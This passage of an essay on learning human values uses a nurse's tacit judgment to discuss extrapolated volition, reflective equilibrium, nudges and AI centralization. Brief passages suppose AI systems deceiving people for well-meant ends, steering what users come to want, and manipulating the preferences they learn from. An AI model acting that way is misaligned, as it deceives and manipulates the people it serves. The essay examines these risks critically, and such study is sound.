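A complete simulation of the nurse, which nobody can build, would keep her ability to sense when something is wrong as well as her opinions. Yudkowsky describes the ideal result as what would happen if we gave someone new knowledge, had her think for a year, or watched what she believed after growing up for fifty years. A year of thinking could affect the nurse quite differently from fifty years of living. Alone in a room, she would get out of practice and have only her memories to consult. If she kept working, she could test each new conclusion at the bedside and drop the ones that felt wrong there. The objection doesn't apply to a simulation in which she keeps working, because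 she never has to reason from a description of her own skill.

However, she would need simulated patients. If they were detailed enough to feel fear, the hospital would be creating frightened people so that she could give them bad news. If they only imitated fear, she would be practicing on someone's theory of how frightened people behave, and her idea of kindness might slowly adapt to that theory. Yudkowsky recognizes that a very detailed simulation might be a person, and worries that ruling out such simulations could bias the results.

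Combining everyone's wishes might also erase what is distinctive about the nurse. Yudkowsky suggests that many fine details of individual minds may have too little in common with the rest of humanity to affect the result. The difference between the nurse's idea of kindness and her ward's could easily be such a detail. Losing it would do her little harm if the system set only a few background rules and left people to run their own lives, as he hopes it would.

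In the third version, the nurse herself keeps working and makes her own decisions with a system's advice. The system might point out patterns in her charts that would trouble her, or tell her how earlier patients fared. She still uses her skill, so the objection hardly applies. Advice could still disrupt her judgment if it came in the middle of a conversation or made her justify every pause. She would also continue making mistakes whenever she rejected good advice, and this arrangement doesn't help patients she never meets.

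### Judging cases and correcting habits

John Rawls's account of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) helps answer the objection. He describes a person who goes back and forth between her principles and her judgments about particular cases, adjusting each until they fit together. He calls the result **reflective equilibrium**. In a 1951 paper, he had required the judgments to be intuitive, meaning that the person didn't reach them by consciously applying a principle.

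The nurse can therefore reflect without starting from her list. If someone proposes that she tell every patient immediately, she can imagine the woman whose daughter is on a plane, feel that it would be wrong to tell her now, and reject the rule without having to say what is wrong with it.

Modeling a nurse's reflection on an imagined case preserves her unstated values only if the case contains what she would respond to at the bedside. If a written case describes the patient as frightened, she doesn't have to notice the fear herself, so a recording would be a better test. Rawls sets aside judgments people make when upset or frightened. That is sensible in a theory of justice, but here it might exclude some of what the nurse learns beside a dying man.

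Reflection can also correct bad habits. Both the manager and applicants from one ethnic group would be better off without his snap judgment about them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) treats a person's current values as provisional hypotheses open to disciplined revision. It offers a formal guarantee that learning about one's own values is worthwhile, but assumes that thinking takes almost no time or other resources. That assumption may not hold for the nurse if she has to think while a patient waits.

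An objector therefore has to show that reflection drops good unspoken responses, or that it drops unspoken responses for bad reasons. The fitted model does both when it drops waiting with the ten patients because it has no data on where they were looking.

### Many possible reflections

Even with a perfect simulation, someone would have to decide what kind of reflection the nurse should go through. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value, doubts that there is a single idealized version. If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written in one line of its program, we could make the robot smarter and check that the line hadn't changed. But a person's values aren't separate from her beliefs and habits, so we can't easily tell which changes would help her see what she already values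 and which would give her new values.

The order of her experiences may matter too. Suppose one simulated nurse spends ten years in a hospice and then ten in an emergency department, while another works in the reverse order. The first might come to see bad news as something to share over several days. The second might come to see most delays as cowardice, and later interpret the delays she sees in the hospice as cowardice too. They could end up knowing the same facts and still disagree about how quickly to share bad news.

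Asking each of them whether her route was a good one won't help much. Carlsmith points out that a process that gives people certain values will often make them glad they went through it, even if it was brainwashing. We could ask the present nurse which route she trusts, but she might be mistaken. To ask an improved version of her, we would first have to decide how to improve her.

This problem is especially serious for unspoken values. If the nurse has stated a principle, we can check whether the simulated nurse still accepts it after twenty years. To check whether she still notices the same things in a patient's face, we would have to watch both nurses at work, and even then we might not know which differences were improvements.

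Carlsmith accepts that possible versions of a person may agree about a lot. Hardly any version of the nurse would lie to patients to get home early, and the hospital could rely on this. He thinks that where the versions disagree, the actual person has to choose, and that she partly makes herself who she is by choosing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, likewise doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

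Yudkowsky's idea of *distance* limits the damage. A volition is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it to her, and at a long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people should extrapolate their friends' wishes only over short distances, because we are bad at extrapolating and too eager to run other people's lives. The hospital would be wise to follow the same rule.

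*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to our aspirations and not our flaws, proposes fixed limits instead. A system that followed extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deceptions, whereas fixed limits would keep it honest regardless. This would protect the nurse's hatred of deception, but only because that value is one of the easiest to state.

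### Values that come from living a certain way

Some values may be impossible to discover by reflection alone. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. People deciding whether to become parents can't know what it will be like for them, and they may later judge the decision by values they don't yet have.

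In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers people who deliberately try to acquire a value. A student might take a music appreciation class hoping to love classical music, though she can't yet hear what is so good about it. Callard thinks the student can act rationally on her grasp of that value even though she knows her grasp is weak.

The student nurse is in a similar position. In his first week, "let's wait and see" would not sound like a lie to him, however long he reflected on honesty. He would have to acquire that reaction by working on a ward. A system that extrapolated his values could either leave the reaction out or simulate years of practice, and to simulate them it would have to choose a ward. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, makes a similar point by comparing a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist curious about a mathematical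 puzzle, each of whom cares about something that is part of the life he leads.

Callard's account also offers some support for extrapolation. If the student is already trying to become a nurse who hears false notes, his later values continue something he had begun, so they are more plausibly his own than any values he might happen to pick up. Giving him time on the ward would still be safer than guessing how he will turn out.

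### Planners who know what people really want

Economists have argued for years over a more modest form of idealization. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend **nudges**, changes in how options are presented that predictably alter people's choices without forbidding anything or greatly changing the incentives. For example, an employer might enroll workers in a pension unless they opt out. The usual justification is that workers would choose the pension themselves if they avoided certain mistakes. Rizzo and Whitman doubt that planners can know this. They add that people may have their own ways of managing a weakness, so a bias measured in a laboratory may be much smaller in daily life.

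Festré and Østbye think this criticism should have made more use of Polanyi. If all knowledge has a tacit part that depends on the knower and the context, then planners can't collect the errors found in experiments and correct them everywhere. They also draw on the economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues, who accuse behavioral economists of imagining an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. On this view, a planner who removed the shell would find the person's true preferences. But quick, unexplained responses aren't always mistakes. Festré and Østbye point out that athletes often perform worse when they start to deliberate. Removing every such response from the nurse would leave something like her four principles.

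Festré and Østbye conclude that tacit knowledge makes nudging illegitimate, and they prefer education. They cite Gerd Gigerenzer's example of letters inviting women to breast cancer screening, which often say that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20 percent. That is a drop from about 5 to 4 deaths per 1,000 women over ten years, which sounds much smaller. Women who see the absolute numbers can judge for themselves.

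The criticism of the inner rational agent seems right, but the conclusion is too strong. The screening letters are flawed because they mislead people about numbers that anyone can state, which has little to do with tacit knowledge. An employer also has to choose a default for workers who never fill in the pension form, whether or not she has a theory of their true preferences.

Extrapolated volition doesn't have to assume an inner rational agent either, because a full simulation could keep the nurse's quick responses and let them develop. The hospital's fitted model is much closer to what Sugden and his colleagues criticize, because it removes what looks like error from her behavior and presents the rest as what she wants.

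### When headquarters knows what the nurse knows

AI may also change who should make the decision. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" by capturing tacit local knowledge in a form that others can use, and by letting a central office process far more information.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafes in the same chain. Each manager has local knowledge, such as what the neighborhood likes to eat, and each cafe has physical assets, such as ovens, which produce nothing of value without that knowledge. Everyone first decides how much effort to put into learning and improving the business, and they later divide the proceeds according to what each could contribute to different groups. A manager who owns her ovens could still earn something if negotiations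 with headquarters failed, so she has a stronger reason to learn what her customers want.

If the manager can't pass on her knowledge, her ovens are useless without her. Headquarters would therefore gain no extra incentive from owning them, while she would lose her fallback income and some of her reason to invest. Total output is higher if she owns them, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of incentives.

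If AI can transfer the knowledge, headquarters can own it together with the ovens and coordinate the two cafes. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value she could produce alone. Central ownership is then sure to yield more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. The 3 appears because, in her share, her fallback counts three times as much as her partnership with headquarters.

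Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then allow for *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of their businesses. Central ownership is sure to win if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafes and α still at 0.2, central ownership wins if headquarters can keep track of five cafes and λ is above about 2.49. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. Central ownership may also win when λ is below these thresholds.

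For Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, codified knowledge includes patterns stored in a trained network, which headquarters can copy even if nobody can explain them in words. In this sense, the hospital could codify the nurse's skill from recordings while she still told every student that it depends on the person.

The model covers knowledge of ends much less well. It assumes a function that gives the value of what each group produces, and compares ownership arrangements by how much value they produce. That is reasonable for a cafe, where the manager and headquarters can agree to count revenue. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and this didn't require anyone to settle what the stores' purpose was. The nurse and her hospital, however, may disagree about what makes a conversation good. If the hospital counts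 finished conversations, central control may well produce more of them, but the model gives no way to judge whether the hospital should count them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call human preferences a form of knowledge that machines may always have difficulty learning perfectly, especially when the preferences are unusual. They expect such human advantages to shrink as AI improves. They also note that people may want a human judge or therapist even if a machine would do as well. That preference is separate from whether the machine lacks information. For example, a patient may want to hear bad news from a nurse without thinking that the nurse has information the hospital's system lacks.

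The model could be extended to treat knowledge of ends as another asset that headquarters might acquire. But that knowledge needs continual investment, because people keep learning what kindness requires, and central ownership weakens the nurse's reason to make that investment. Even an excellent record of what the hospital's nurses care about might therefore become outdated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry more generally that centralization will concentrate political power and discourage people from investing in their own abilities.

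### A system that changes what it learns from

The hospital's system would also influence the nurse while it learned from her. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so asking about a preference can change it. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preferences and beliefs at each step depend partly on what the system has just done and how it presented the options.

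This makes it hard to say which preferences the system should serve. Kanwal and Tran discuss work by Micah Carroll and others, who find that existing training methods favor the preferences a person has at different times. A system that imitates demonstrations serves the preferences she had at the start, while one trained on her feedback serves those she has after interacting with it. A cautious rule would let the system act only if the result were at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she might have, but this would often prevent it from acting.

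Kanwal and Tran propose limits on influence instead. One is that the person should accept, in retrospect, how things went. This has the weakness that Carlsmith identified, because five years with the system might have taught the nurse to approve of it. Kanwal and Tran therefore want separate protection against manipulation. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that models of preference usually can't distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones, because they don't represent the reasons for a change.

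Other proposals continue to rely on the person's own judgment. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model guides users through a conversation about how an AI agent should behave and helps them turn vague values into definite preferences. The nurse could correct the system this way, though she would need to do it again after more time with patients. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that people should also be able to refuse or leave, revise their aims, and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices, because an assistant can pursue what someone says she wants while gradually making it harder for her to want anything else.

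Even a nurse who is free to refuse may work on a ward that the system has changed. If it suggests sentences to every new nurse, most of the hospital's recordings will contain those sentences after ten years. A system trained on those recordings will predict the nurses very accurately because the nurses learned from its predecessor. The hospital could keep a few wards without suggestions for comparison and record what nurses do when they reject a suggestion, but it would have to start while some nurses still remember how they worked before the system.
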